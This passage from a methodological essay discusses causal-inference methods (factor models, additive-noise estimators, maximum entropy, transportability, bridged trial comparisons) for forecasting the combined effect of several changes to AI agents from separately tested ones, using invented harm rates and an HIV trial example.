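The inner average comes from the second experiment with the rule on, and the outer average uses the mix of C and W from the first experiment with the new lookup. Unlike the two-stage formula, this one allows the lookup to affect harm directly. But it requires the second experiment to include runs with the new lookup for every relevant combination of C and W, so some runs must have both changes. Those runs could come from a gradual rollout but not from strict one-at-a-time tests. A plain average of the runs with both changes could be misleading, because the customers who happened to have the new lookup may differ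 from the rest.

Jung and colleagues give three estimators. The first fits a regression that predicts harm in the second experiment, applies it to the first experiment's runs with the new lookup, and averages the predictions. The second reweights the runs with both changes so that their mix of C and W matches the first experiment. The third adds a weighted average of the regression's errors to the first estimate. This *doubly robust* estimator is unbiased if either the regression or the weights are correct. Part of its error depends on the product of the regression's error and the weights' error, so if each is off by about a tenth, the product is about a hundredth.

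In simulations with 2,000 to 10,000 samples, the doubly robust estimator still converged to the right answer when Jung and colleagues deliberately misspecified one of its two models. They report similar behavior on data from Project STAR, a school experiment on class sizes. The researchers knew the graphs in the simulations were correct, so the simulations test the estimators but not how hard it is to find a valid graph. The method also assumes that both experiments draw on the same mix of requests.

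For three or more interventions, the conditions require that later interventions don't affect earlier stages. The analyst then works backwards from the last stage, using the outcome predicted at each stage as the outcome to predict at the stage before it.

### When each intervention changes its own factor

Drawing the arrows in a causal graph is difficult when variables influence each other in a loop. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues avoid arrows by using an *interventional factor model*, in which the probability of each behavior is proportional to a product of factors. The analyst needs to know which interventions change which factor, but not the factors themselves.

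Suppose there are two interventions and each changes its own factor. Write p10(x) for the probability of behavior x with only the first intervention on, and similarly for the others. Then, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one,

- p00(x) is f1(x; off) × f2(x; off),
- p10(x) is f1(x; on) × f2(x; off), and
- p01(x) is f1(x; off) × f2(x; on).

If we multiply the last two and divide by the first, both "off" factors cancel, which leaves f1(x; on) × f2(x; on). The combined distribution is therefore proportional to p10 × p01 / p00. For example, an agent might have three possible behaviors:

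| | Completes the request | Hands it to a person | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither intervention, p00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| First only, p10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Second only, p01 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| p10 × p01 / p00 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Divided by the total, 1.19 | **0.50** | **0.45** | **0.04** |

Adding the separate effects would give 0.50, 0.55 and −0.05.

With only two behaviors, success and failure, the formula is the log-odds rule. Dividing the probability of success by the probability of failure cancels the constant, so the combined odds are odds10 × odds01 / odds00. The log-odds rule poorly predicted the results for the office agents and the Lean tools, so assuming separate factors doesn't improve the prediction if the evaluator has only pass rates.

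A more detailed record can change the forecast. In the two-stage example, the formula gives the correct 2.4% when the analyst applies it to the four combinations of account result and harm, because the lookup changes only the factor for the account result and the rule changes only the factor for harm given that result. When she applies it to the overall harm rates, it gives 1.8%, because those rates do not separate the two factors.

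If two interventions change the same factor, the evaluator has to test them together. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove that these tests must cover every combination of settings within each factor. In the Lean experiment, for example, compiler feedback and search seemed to provide much of the same information, so one could treat them as changing one factor and drafts as changing another. The forecast for all three tools then uses the measured 62.0% for feedback plus search, together with the results for drafts alone and for no tools. This forecast is 68.3%, compared with 80.7% from the three separate results and a measured rate of 60.5%. One joint test therefore removes more than half of the error, but drafts probably share a factor with the other tools too.

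The formula also requires the same behaviors to be possible in every condition, which is a problem when an intervention adds a tool. An agent without a refund tool never issues a refund, so both the numerator and p00 are zero for that behavior. An analyst could use broader categories, such as "resolves the request", but would then need a new assumption that the interventions contribute separate factors for those categories.

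### Evidence for factor models and how to test them

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tried their models on two biological problems. The first used measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human cells, with four interventions. They trained on the baseline and the four single interventions and predicted the other 11 combinations. The second used a simulated network of ten genes, and they trained on 11 conditions and predicted all 45 pairs.

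Neither source provided results for the joint interventions, so the researchers trained simulators on the available data and treated their output as the truth. One kind of simulator followed a directed graph and the other a factor model. Prediction methods generally did best when they shared the simulator's assumptions, although some versions of the factor model did well with both kinds. A standard machine-learning method with no structural assumptions did surprisingly well on the gene network, where it performed almost the same as linear regression. It did worse on the protein data, where the effects were less additive. These experiments suggest that the right structure helps when effects don't add, but they don't test whether real joint interventions follow a factor model.

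The baseline and single-intervention results can't show whether two interventions have separate factors. Any three distributions that give every behavior a positive probability fit the model, because the analyst can always set f2 to 1 when the second intervention is off and to p01/p00 when it is on. Measuring the combination tests the model directly, since the result should match p10 × p01 / p00 for every behavior. A match for one pair is some evidence for the model but doesn't establish it for other pairs.

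The separate tests can check more specific claims. If the lookup changes only the factor for the account result, then turning it on should leave the harm rate for each account result unchanged. If any of those rates change, the analyst can reject that factorization without testing the combination. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues also provide prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage, assuming the factorization is right.

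### Where would the graph come from?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody has a verified causal graph of a language model's behavior. A model reads its whole prompt at once, so a rule about refunds can affect how it uses a search tool, writes a plan or answers an unrelated question. An accurate graph would need arrows from every part of the prompt to every part of the output, so it would rule out almost nothing. The prompt rules and service files for the office agents entered the same model's context, so there was no good reason to give them separate factors. The problem is worse for a fine-tune, which changes the weights used in every call to the model.

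Graphs of individual reasoning steps have a similar problem. *Project Ariadne* (2026) represents an agent's run as a structural causal model in which the answer depends on the query and the entire sequence of reasoning steps. To measure the effect of changing one step, the method replaces it with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there, which may change all the later steps. This measures the effect well, but the graph gives no way to calculate it without the rerun.

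A more promising reply is that developers can draw a graph of the harness from its code, without understanding what happens inside each model call. The code determines which component receives which inputs, whether a tool is available, and what passes from one call to the next. If the second call starts with a fresh context and receives only the first call's logged output and the customer's request, the first call can influence it only through that output, as long as the two calls don't share memory, files or other outside state.

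Recent work on agents built from separate modules uses graphs at this level, though the graphs don't always come from code. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (2025) describes a system that constrains an agent's decisions to follow a causal graph the user defines over the modules of a workflow. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) instead recovers the graph from data. Its method predicts how an intervention changes one module, then passes that change only to the modules connected to it. A graph from either source could omit a real connection, and the forecast would then be wrong in the same way as one that wrongly assumes additivity.

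A graph read correctly from code shows that the second call depends on the first only through the full text it receives. That text is rarely the same twice, so an evaluator can't estimate the harm rate for each possible text. She can estimate it for a summary, such as whether the agent opened the right account, but the code doesn't guarantee that the summary captures everything that matters. Two outputs that identify the right account may still differ in ways that affect what the second call does.

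If the stages are separate, the evaluator can avoid the summary by saving the full outputs from the test of the first change and feeding them, with the original requests, to the second stage with its change on. This is a joint test, but it reuses the first stage's runs. It works particularly well for a filter that checks the agent's final response, because the evaluator can run the filter on responses saved from the test of a new prompt rule. But if the agent sees that the filter blocked its response and tries again, the filter also affects what the agent writes next, and the saved responses no longer give the combined result.

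## When does an assumption about the form of the effects suffice?

A causal graph shows which variables can affect which, but not how their effects combine. When the graph doesn't determine a joint effect, an analyst can add an assumption about the equations, for example that each action contributes separately to the outcome. Three results based on such assumptions were developed for the free version of the problem, in which an evaluator sets one action and the system chooses the others. They also use *observational data*, from runs in which nobody sets any action. Researchers have tested all three mainly on simulated data, where they can calculate the true joint effect but must decide how the simulated system works.

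### Noise that adds to the outcome

*Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* contains a theorem for systems of this form, shown here for two actions:

- X1 = U1
- X2 = f2(X1) + U2
- Y = f_Y(X1, X2) + U_Y

The functions can have any shape, so the effects of the two actions on Y may interact. The U's are noise terms that represent everything unrecorded. They can be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. For example, a hard question might make an agent read more, reason for longer and still score lower. The theorem assumes that the noise is added to the rest of each equation and that the noise terms jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero.

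Since U_Y averages zero, the joint effect E[Y | do(x1, x2)] is just f_Y(x1, x2). Observational runs with the same values of X1 and X2 have a different average, f_Y(x1, x2) + E[U_Y | x1, x2]. The extra term is the bias from hidden causes. With Gaussian noise, it equals β1·u1 + β2·u2, where u1 and u2 are the values of the actions' noise terms in those runs. The β's solve two equations:

- σ_Y1 = β1·σ11 + β2·σ12
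- σ_Y2 = β1·σ12 + β2·σ22

Here σ12 is the *covariance* of U1 and U2 (a measure of how much they vary together), σ11 is the variance of U1, and so on. An analyst who knows these numbers can subtract the bias. Nobody observes U_Y, but she can find its covariances by comparing experiments.

Suppose X1 is how much a research agent reads, X2 is how much it reasons, and Y is the score of its answer, all measured relative to their averages. The true equations, which the analyst doesn't know, are f2 = 0.5·X1 and f_Y = 2·X1 + 3·X2 + X1·X2. U1 and U2 each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. She wants the average score under do(X1 = 2, X2 = 2), which is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14. She can work it out as follows:

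1. **The actions' own noise.** Runs in which an evaluator sets X1 show that X2 averages half of X1, which gives f2. In the observational runs, U1 is X1 and U2 is X2 − f2(X1), so she can calculate their variances and covariance.
2. **The bias that goes with X1.** When an evaluator sets X1 to 2, X2 averages 1 and the score averages 9. The analyst then takes runs from the other experiment, in which an evaluator set X2 and the agent happened to choose X1 = 2. She weights them so that X2 has the same distribution as before, and their average is 3. The amounts of reading and reasoning now match, so the drop of 6 must come from hidden causes that accompany the agent's own choice of X1 = 2. That is −3 per unit, so σ_Y1 = −3.
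3. **The bias that goes with X2.** Runs with X1 set to 2 in which the agent chose X2 = 2 average 11. Runs with X2 set to 2 in which the agent chose X1 = 2 average 8. Both averages contain f_Y(2, 2), so they differ only in their bias. The bias is −6 in the second group and must therefore be −3 in the first, where U2 = 2 − 1 = 1. So σ_Y2 = −3.
4. **The joint effect.** Observational runs with X1 = 2 and X2 = 2 average 8, and in these runs U1 = 2 and U2 = 1. Solving the two equations gives β1 = β2 = −2, so the bias is −6 and the joint effect is 8 + 6 = 14.

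The last step depends on the covariance between U1 and U2. If the analyst had added the two biases, −6 and −3, she would have corrected by 9 and arrived at 17. A hard question raises both reading and reasoning, so the two biases partly reflect the same cause, and adding them counts that cause twice.

With two actions, she could also skip the last step. The runs with X2 set to 2 and X1 freely chosen average 8, and subtracting their bias of −6 again gives 14. This shortcut requires additive noise but not Gaussian noise, so a disagreement between the two answers would suggest that the Gaussian assumption is wrong. With three or more actions, every single-variable experiment leaves at least two free, so she needs the combined bias from several free choices, which she can calculate from the covariances. The paper's proof covers any number of actions by adding them one at a time.

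The researchers first tested the method on simulated systems with three actions. Some of these systems included products of pairs of actions. As the researchers increased the size of each dataset from 100 to 25,600 samples, the error in the predicted joint effects fell towards zero. An ordinary regression on the pooled data remained biased however much data it had.

The researchers also built a simulator from a gene network, with nine genes as actions and a tenth as the outcome. With enough data, their method did almost as well as a model with the true parameters. When they allowed stronger correlations between the noise terms, the regression got much worse but their method did not. Its predictions were least certain for combinations that rarely occurred in the observational data. But they had fitted the simulator as an additive Gaussian model, so the test doesn't show how well the method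 works in a system that violates the assumption.

Language models often violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers only continuous variables, which excludes on/off prompt rules and pass/fail grades. It also requires hidden causes to shift the outcome by the same amount whatever the agent does. In the refund agent example, an ambiguous request may do little harm unless the agent issues a refund, so the effect of the ambiguity depends on the action. A maximum score causes a similar problem, because an easy question can't add ten points to a score that is already 98 out of 100.

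Redundancy between the actions is less of a problem because f_Y can have any shape. The assumption is therefore most plausible for quantities such as the amount of reasoning or the strength of a steering vector, when the outcome stays far from its limits.

A joint test can check the assumption of additive noise as well as the predicted averages. If an evaluator sets both actions, Y is f_Y(x1, x2) plus the same noise U_Y at every combination, so the spread of scores should also be the same at every combination. If the spread shrinks as the average score rises, the noise isn't additive, even if the predicted averages are right.

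### One contribution per action

Kekić and colleagues make a different trade. Their outcome is a sum of separate terms, each containing one action and its own hidden cause. For two actions,

Y = f1(A1, C1) + f2(A2, C2) + noise

A hidden cause can now change the size of its own action's effect. For example, an ambiguous request might affect the outcome only when the agent issues a refund. The argument also works for on/off actions. However, it assumes that the actions don't interact with each other.

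To derive the estimator, let F1 be the average contribution of the first action when an evaluator sets it, and G1 its average contribution when the system chooses it. They can differ because a free choice carries information about C1. Define F2 and G2 in the same way, and let the *intervention indicator* R1 be 1 if an evaluator set the first action and 0 otherwise, with R2 doing the same for the second. The average outcome in any dataset is then

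R1·F1 + (1 − R1)·G1 + R2·F2 + (1 − R2)·G2

Suppose A1 is opening the account record and A2 is issuing a refund. Among runs with an open record and a refund, the harm rates might be:

| What the evaluator set | R1 | R2 | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | G1 + G2 | 12% |
| Record only | 1 | 0 | F1 + G2 | 10% |
| Refund only | 0 | 1 | G1 + F2 | 7% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | F1 + F2 | ? |

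Adding the two middle rows and subtracting the top one cancels both G's and leaves F1 + F2 = 10 + 7 − 12 = 5%. This requires C1 and C2 to be independent and each to influence only its own action. Otherwise the agent's choice to issue a refund would also carry information about C1, and the first action's contribution in the second row would no longer be F1.

When the actions take many values, the analyst replaces F1, F2, G1 and G2 with functions of the actions. She fits all of them to the pooled data, using the indicators to select the functions that apply to each run, and then predicts with both indicators equal to 1. The data don't determine the functions individually, because adding a point to F1 and G1 and subtracting one from F2 and G2 leaves every row of the table unchanged. This doesn't matter, because it leaves the joint prediction unchanged too.

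Kekić and colleagues tested their estimator on 100 simulated causal models with five actions each. It was more accurate than an estimator that used only observational data. Its error came close to that of a model trained directly on joint interventions, but it needed more than ten times as much data as that model for similar accuracy.

With five actions, the simple version of the formula adds five single-intervention averages and subtracts four times the observational average. If every dataset is the same size and equally noisy, the variance of the result is 5 + 4² = 21 times that of one direct measurement. The fitted estimator shares information across many values of the actions, so the factor of 21 doesn't predict how much data it needs. But an evaluator who can run the joint test may need less data for it than for the prediction.

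In a controlled evaluation, a factor that the evaluator doesn't turn on is off, so there are no free choices to correct for. The formula then becomes f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0), which is the rule of adding the separate effects. The theorem removes the bias that hidden causes introduce, but it gives no reason to expect the effects to add.

For language models, the evidence for additivity is discouraging, at least for success rates. Zhang and colleagues measured an average interaction of −11.1 points between compiler feedback and search, and Li and colleagues found interactions of −44 to −60 points in the office agents they built on stronger models. Redundancy, ceilings and a shared context can all produce such interactions. Additivity is easier to defend for an outcome such as cost, if each component makes its own calls and doesn't change how often the others run.

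Free runs allow for some interaction if they contain the combination of interest. Suppose the outcome includes an extra term h(A1, A2) for an interaction between the actions themselves. All three measured rows of the table contain h, and h + h − h leaves h, so the three-row calculation still gives the right answer. The fitted estimator would need a matching term to do the same. Neither method can handle a hidden cause of one action that also changes the effect of the other. For example, an ambiguity in the request might prompt a refund and also make an open record more dangerous. Controlled one-at-a-time tests never contain the combination, so forecasts from them depend entirely on h being zero.

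To test the assumption, an evaluator can set both actions and compare the harm rate with the forecast of 5%. If the measured rate is 9% and the confidence interval for the difference between it and the forecast excludes zero, the assumption fails on that scale. Actions with large separate effects make a better test, because ceilings and redundancy have little influence on the combined effect of two small ones.

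### Adding groups instead of single interventions

Kekić and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of actions. Actions within a group can interact in any way, as long as the groups' contributions add up and someone tests the actions in each group together.

Suppose the refund company has five changes. Three are in the prompt: the confirmation rule, a tone guide and a page of refund instructions. Two are in the software around the model: a cap on refunds and a check on account numbers. With none of them, the agent does harm in 20% of test conversations. With invented numbers, the changes in that rate are:

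| Group | Each change alone | Sum | Whole group, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompt changes | −4, −3, −5 | −12 | −6 |
| Two software changes | −3, −4 | −7 | −5 |

Adding the five separate effects gives a predicted harm rate of 20 − 19 = 1%. Adding the two group effects gives 20 − 11 = 9%, because the group tests include the overlap within each group. The second forecast needs tests of only three conditions: no changes, all three prompt changes, and both software changes. To forecast all 32 combinations, the company would need to test the 8 combinations of prompt changes and the 4 combinations of software changes, which make 11 conditions because both sets include the one with everything off. The factor models of Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues require the same kind of testing within groups, but combine the groups by multiplying probabilities.

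One test with all five changes can refute the forecast of 9%. If the forecast is wrong, a likely reason is that the confirmation rule in the prompt and the refund cap in the software prevent harm in the same conversations. Grouping changes by the failures they address may therefore work better than grouping them by where they are implemented.

In the Lean experiment, the prediction varied by more than 10 points depending on which two tools were grouped. Adding all three separate effects predicted 79.3% faithful translations with all three tools, but the measured rate was 60.5%. Grouping feedback with search and leaving drafts separate gives 62.0 + 24.5 − 19.75 = 66.8%. Grouping drafts with feedback gives 72.0%, and grouping drafts with search gives 77.5%. The most accurate grouping combines the two tools that use the same Lean installation, but its prediction is still 6 points too high.

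### Choosing the least committed answer

Garrido Mejia and colleagues use less information. Their data can be *marginal*, meaning that each result gives the outcome for one action, averaged over whatever the other actions happened to be, so no dataset has to record all the actions and the outcome together. But they assume no hidden confounders, which excludes the kind of counterexample in which an unrecorded feature of the request affects both the agent's actions and the harm.

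They argue that for two on/off actions this is enough to determine the joint effect. The analyst wants four outcome rates, one for each combination of actions. She has four results, from setting X1 to 0, X1 to 1, X2 to 0 and X2 to 1. Each result is a weighted average of two of the unknown rates, and she knows the weights because she knows how often the system takes the action she left free, so she has four equations for four unknowns.

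The result fails as stated because the four equations need not be independent. If X1 and X2 vary independently, averaging the two results for X1 gives the overall outcome rate, and so does averaging the two results for X2, so the fourth equation follows from the other three. For example, two systems with no hidden confounder might each choose X1 and X2 by separate fair coin flips. In the first system, Y is 1 when exactly one action is on. In the second, Y is another fair coin flip. Setting either action alone makes Y equal 1 50% of the time in both systems, but setting both actions to 1 makes Y equal 1 0% of the time in the first system and 50% in the second.

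The four equations do determine all four rates if one action influences the other and there are still no hidden confounders. For instance, an agent that searches may be more likely to use a calculator afterwards. The share of runs with X2 on then differs between the runs with X1 on and the runs with X1 off, which makes the four equations independent.

As the number of actions grows, there are soon far fewer equations than unknowns. With k on/off actions, there are 2^k unknown rates. Setting one action at a time gives only 2k equations, and if the actions are independent, only k + 1 of them add information. Five independent actions give 6 useful equations for 32 unknowns, and ten give 11 for 1,024.

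Setting several actions at once adds equations but may still not be enough. Suppose the system chooses each action by a fair coin flip, and Y is 1 when an odd number of them are on. In any experiment that leaves at least one action free, Y is 1 with probability 50%.

When many sets of rates fit the results, Garrido Mejia and colleagues choose the one with *maximum entropy*, which makes the outcome as unpredictable as the results allow. To find it, they attach an unknown multiplier to each measured result and maximize the entropy subject to those constraints. Garrido Mejia and colleagues prove that the solution always belongs to the exponential family, a standard class of distributions. When each constraint involves one on/off action and a yes-or-no outcome, this means

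ln(p / (1 − p)) = λ0 + λ1·x1 + λ2·x2

This is additivity on the log-odds scale, the assumption behind the rule that did worst for the office agents. Here, though, the λ's must reproduce averages over the other action instead of results with the other action off.

Suppose an agent uses each of two tools in half of its runs, independently of the other. Its success rate is 70% when an evaluator forces either tool on and 30% when she forces it off. A range of success rates for the combinations fits these results. Maximum entropy gives 90% with both tools, 50% with one and 10% with neither, but 80%, 60% and 0% also fit, as do 100%, 40% and 20%.

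In simulated tests by Garrido Mejia and colleagues, the residuals were around 5%, but the error in a particular system can be much larger. In the example where Y is 1 when exactly one action is on, maximum entropy predicts 50% for every combination and is wrong by 50 points each time.

When a language model freely chooses which tools to call, it is hard to believe that there are no hidden confounders, because the wording of a request affects both that choice and whether the model succeeds. The harness can log the full request, but an evaluator can't estimate a separate success rate for every wording.

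The assumption holds in controlled tests, where the evaluator sets every factor. But those tests measure only three cells of the table and leave the fourth unconstrained, so maximum entropy sets it to 50%. For the original refund agent, with measured harm rates of 4%, 2% and 10%, the method would predict harm in half of all conversations when both changes are on.

In the example with two tools, a joint test could distinguish between two kinds of failure. If there are no hidden confounders, the single-tool results are consistent with any success rate from 80% to 100% for the combination. A measured rate of 82% would mean that maximum entropy had given the wrong value within that range. If the rate were clearly below 80%, no set of success rates could match all the results, and the analyst would have to give up an assumption about the system itself, such as the absence of hidden confounders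 or the independence of the two tools.

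## When can a result from one evaluation setting be used in another?

The calculations so far assume that the separate tests and the combined system share one evaluation setting, but often they don't. A company may test a change on short, simple tasks and then deploy it to customers who bring longer ones, or run it in a harness that another team maintains. Researchers usually discuss such differences as threats to a study's *external validity*, meaning reasons why its results might not hold elsewhere. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) instead ask which assumptions would justify applying a result in a different setting. Their answer, the theory of transportability, grew out of work they began publishing in 2011.

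### Marking where two settings differ

A *selection diagram* is a causal graph with extra nodes, usually drawn as squares. Each of these *selection nodes* points to a variable whose equation or background noise may differ between the two settings. Leaving out a selection node is an assumption, just as leaving out an arrow is. If no selection node points to a variable, the analyst assumes that the variable responds to its causes in the same way in both settings.

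Take an office agent with a prompt rule against deleting or forwarding anything without permission. The graph has arrows to unsafe actions from the rule and from the type of task. Different changes of setting put the selection node in different places:

| What differs between the settings | The node points to | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks | Task type | The evaluator can reweight by task type |
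| How readily the agent calls a tool | The tool call | No adjustment if she sets the call herself |
| A safety checker in the harness | Unsafe actions | Reweighting by task type is not enough |
| The model version | Everything the model does | Nothing carries over without further assumptions |

In the second row, setting the call overrides its usual causes, so it doesn't matter that those causes differ between the settings. The last row is the extreme case, where selection nodes point to every variable. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the settings then share no known mechanism, so a result from one can't be used to predict the other.

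### Reweighting by task type

Suppose the rule cuts unsafe actions from 15% to 5% on tasks that involve a single service, such as email, and from 30% to 28% on tasks that involve several. (These numbers, like the others about agents in this section, are invented.) The test suite has 80% single-service tasks, and the deployed agent will get 30%. The average cut is then

- **in the test:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points
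- **in deployment:** 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points

The rule works equally well on each type of task in both settings, but its average effect falls by almost half.

The general formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target setting, x is the intervention, y the outcome and z the task type. The first factor comes from the experiment. The second needs only a count of tasks in deployment, without running the intervention there. Bareinboim and Pearl derive the formula in four steps:

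1. Split the target quantity by task type, which gives Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x)).
2. Replace the first factor with its value from the experiment. This step requires that, once we know the task type and whether the rule is on, knowing which setting a run came from tells us nothing more about the outcome.
3. Drop do(x) from the second factor, because the rule doesn't change which tasks arrive.
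4. What remains is the formula above.

The condition in the second step is called *S-admissibility*. To check it, an analyst deletes the arrows into x from the diagram and confirms that x and z block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome.

Reweighting is unnecessary if the intervention has the same effect on every type of task. Pearl and Bareinboim don't assume this, but they note that assuming no interactions would allow more results to carry over.

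### When the weights are wrong

The condition can fail even if the two settings appear to differ only in their task mix, for example because the recorded variable may stand in for another that matters more. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to use in New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researcher has only a measure of language skill, which is related to age and has no effect on the outcome. The Los Angeles result needs correcting if the cities differ in language skill because New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers are the same age and learn sooner. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the researcher needs to know how the difference arose to decide whether to correct the result.

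Relying on the number of services could lead an evaluator to the same kind of error. Suppose the rule cuts unsafe actions by 12 points on easy tasks and has no effect on hard ones. In the test suite, five sixths of the single-service tasks and one sixth of the multi-service tasks are easy, which produces the measured cuts of 10 and 2 points. If only half of the single-service tasks in deployment are easy, the rule cuts unsafe actions on single-service tasks by 6 points. The average cut in deployment is then 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points instead of 4.4.

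A hidden common cause of task type and harm creates a similar problem. For example, urgent requests might involve more services and also make the agent more careless. If deployment has more multi-service tasks for some other reason, such as a new calendar product, a smaller share of them will be urgent, and the harm rate measured on multi-service tasks in the test won't apply. Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram of this form as a case where the effect can't be computed from the available kind of data, however much of it there is.

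The intervention may also change the variable the evaluator wants to reweight by. The rule can't change how many services a task requires, because that is fixed before the agent starts, but it might reduce how many the agent opens. If the evaluator reweights by the number opened, the weights must be P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of that number in deployment with the rule on. An evaluator could estimate this distribution in a small pilot that only logs which services the agent opens, which takes less work than grading every run for harm.

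*Causal Inference Methods for Combining Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes one common version of the requirement for applying an experiment's result to another population. The analyst must adjust for every characteristic that both differs between the populations and predicts the outcome. Every type of case in the target population must also occur in the experiment. Weighting can make a rare type of task count for more, but only if the experiment includes some results for that type.

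### Two interventions, three settings

Now suppose a second team has tested a check in the harness that asks a person to approve risky actions. Its test suite was half single-service and half multi-service tasks, and the check cut unsafe actions by 4 points on the first type and 8 on the second, an average of 6. Both changes will go into the deployed agent:

| | Neither | Rule only | Check only | Both, by adding |
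|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-service tasks | 15% | 5% | 11% | 1% |
| Multi-service tasks | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| Deployment mix (30/70) | 25.5% | 21.1% | 18.7% | **14.3%** |

Reweighting alone gives the first three numbers in the bottom row. The fourth also assumes that the two effects add up within each type of task, which is untested because neither suite contains a run with both changes on. If the weaker change prevents only harm that the stronger one also prevents, the harm rates with both changes on are 5% and 22% for the two types of task, and the deployed agent does harm in 16.9% of tasks instead of 14.3%.

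The forecast therefore assumes that the effects of the rule and the check add up, and that they carry over to deployment. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Running both changes together on one of the test suites would show only whether the effects add up there. A pilot in deployment with only the rule on would show only whether the rule's effect carries over. Errors from the two assumptions could also cancel, so a correct overall forecast doesn't establish either one.

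Even if the interaction averages zero in a joint test, it may not average zero in deployment, because it can depend on the type of task. Suppose the first team tests both changes on its 80/20 suite and finds harm rates of 0% on single-service tasks and 24% on multi-service tasks. The average is 4.8%, the same as adding the effects predicts, because an interaction of −1 point on the more common single-service tasks offsets one of +4 points on the multi-service tasks. With the deployment mix, the same rates average 16.8%, 2.5 points above the forecast. The evaluator can avoid this error by reporting the joint results for each type of task and reweighting them to match the deployment mix.

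### Combining several sources

Sometimes an analyst can close both gaps with one formula. The two-stage refund agent, which first finds the customer's account and then decides what to do, provides an example. One team tested a new lookup on the real customer database, but with an old model making the decisions. Another tested the confirmation rule with the new decision model, but on an artificial database in which the agent often opened the wrong account:

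| | Wrong account | Harm if right account | Harm if wrong account | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lookup, old decision model | 10% | 4% | 50% | 8.6% |
| Rule, artificial database | 30% | 1% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Both changes in deployment, calculated | 10% | 1% | 20% | **2.9%** |

A selection node points to harm in the first team's diagram and to the account result in the second team's. Neither experiment alone gives the deployment rate, but each contains the part the other lacks. Combining them still requires the earlier conditions for two stages: the new lookup must affect harm only through the logged account result, and the stages must share no hidden cause. The mix of requests must also match, or the analyst must reweight for it.

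Pooling the two overall rates would give about 7.7%, which describes neither experiment nor the deployed agent. Bareinboim and Pearl criticize standard ways of combining studies because averaging blurs the differences between studies instead of using them. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) also points out that an effect can be computable from several sources together even if it can't be transferred from any one of them alone.

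In *General Transportability*, Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) extend their algorithm for combining mixed experiments in one setting so that it works across many settings. The extended algorithm can use any combination of observations and experiments from different settings, and it returns a formula for the target effect whenever one exists. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a corresponding result for interventions that change how an agent chooses instead of fixing its choice, as many prompt rules do.

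A formula is exact only with unlimited data, and with limited data, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the first team ran 220 trials with the rule on, 176 on single-service tasks and 44 on multi-service tasks, and the multi-service trials get 70% of the weight in the deployment average. If results vary equally within both types, the reweighted rate is about as uncertain as one from 86 trials. Jung and Bellot (2024), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation Across Multiple Different Experimental Datasets*, develop estimators that combine several experiments to evaluate a policy, including policies that choose actions according to the context or at random. They prove that the estimators converge quickly and confirm their robustness in simulations, but it is unclear how well the estimators would work on real evaluations.

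### A comparison that no trial had made

A study of HIV treatment shows what such a combination involves in practice. In the 1990s, one American trial, ACTG 175, found that two drugs worked better than one. A later trial, ACTG 320, found that three worked better than two. Neither compared three drugs with one, and by then doctors could no longer ethically assign patients to a single drug. Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Bridged treatment comparisons*, estimated the missing comparison by using two-drug therapy as a bridge:

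(three drugs − one drug) = (three drugs − two drugs) + (two drugs − one drug)

The researchers wanted the difference in risk for people like those in the later trial. This was the risk of death, AIDS or a fall of more than half in CD4 count (a measure of immune cells in the blood) within a year. The later trial had randomly assigned its patients to either two or three drugs, so it gave the first difference directly. The second difference came from the earlier trial, whose patients were healthier, so the researchers had to adjust it.

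The researchers first made the trials as similar as they could. They kept only patients in the earlier trial who were at least 16, had taken zidovudine, the standard drug, for at least three months, and had taken no other HIV drug. This left 813 of 2,493 patients. They then weighted each remaining patient by the estimated odds that someone with the same characteristics would be in the later trial instead of the earlier one, so a patient whose characteristics were three times as common in the later trial counted three times. Further weights corrected for people who dropped out.

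The bridge also provided a test. Both trials had a two-drug group, so after reweighting, the estimated risk in those groups should have been the same throughout the year. Zivich and colleagues compared them four times:

| Adjustment to the earlier trial | P-value for a difference between the two-drug groups |
|---|---|
| None | below 0.001 |
| Reweighted by sex, race, age, injection drug use and ability to carry out daily activities | below 0.001 |
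| Reweighted by CD4 count as well | below 0.001 |
| Both trials limited to CD4 counts from 50 to 300 | 0.09 |

The third adjustment failed because the trials had admitted different patients. The median CD4 count was above 320 in the earlier trial and at most 80 in the later one, so the earlier trial had no patients comparable to the sickest patients in the later one. After reweighting, the earlier trial was almost twice as large as the later one, which was another warning sign because the two should have been about equal.

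Among patients with counts from 50 to 300, the estimated one-year risk was 21 percentage points lower with three drugs than with one (95% confidence interval 8 to 33 points). This estimate excludes the patients with the lowest counts, whom the original question included.

The evidence that the bridge held within this range is moderate. Limiting the range cut the number of patients from 1,969 to 1,034, which made a real difference harder to detect, and a P-value of 0.09 is not very reassuring. The researchers chose the range after seeing the earlier tests fail, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that choice. The two-drug groups also took different second drugs, didanosine or zalcitabine in the earlier trial and lamivudine in the later one. In simulations, the test always detected a missing characteristic, but Zivich and colleagues warn that it can't detect every problem. For example,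 it would miss an error that affects only the one-drug or three-drug group.

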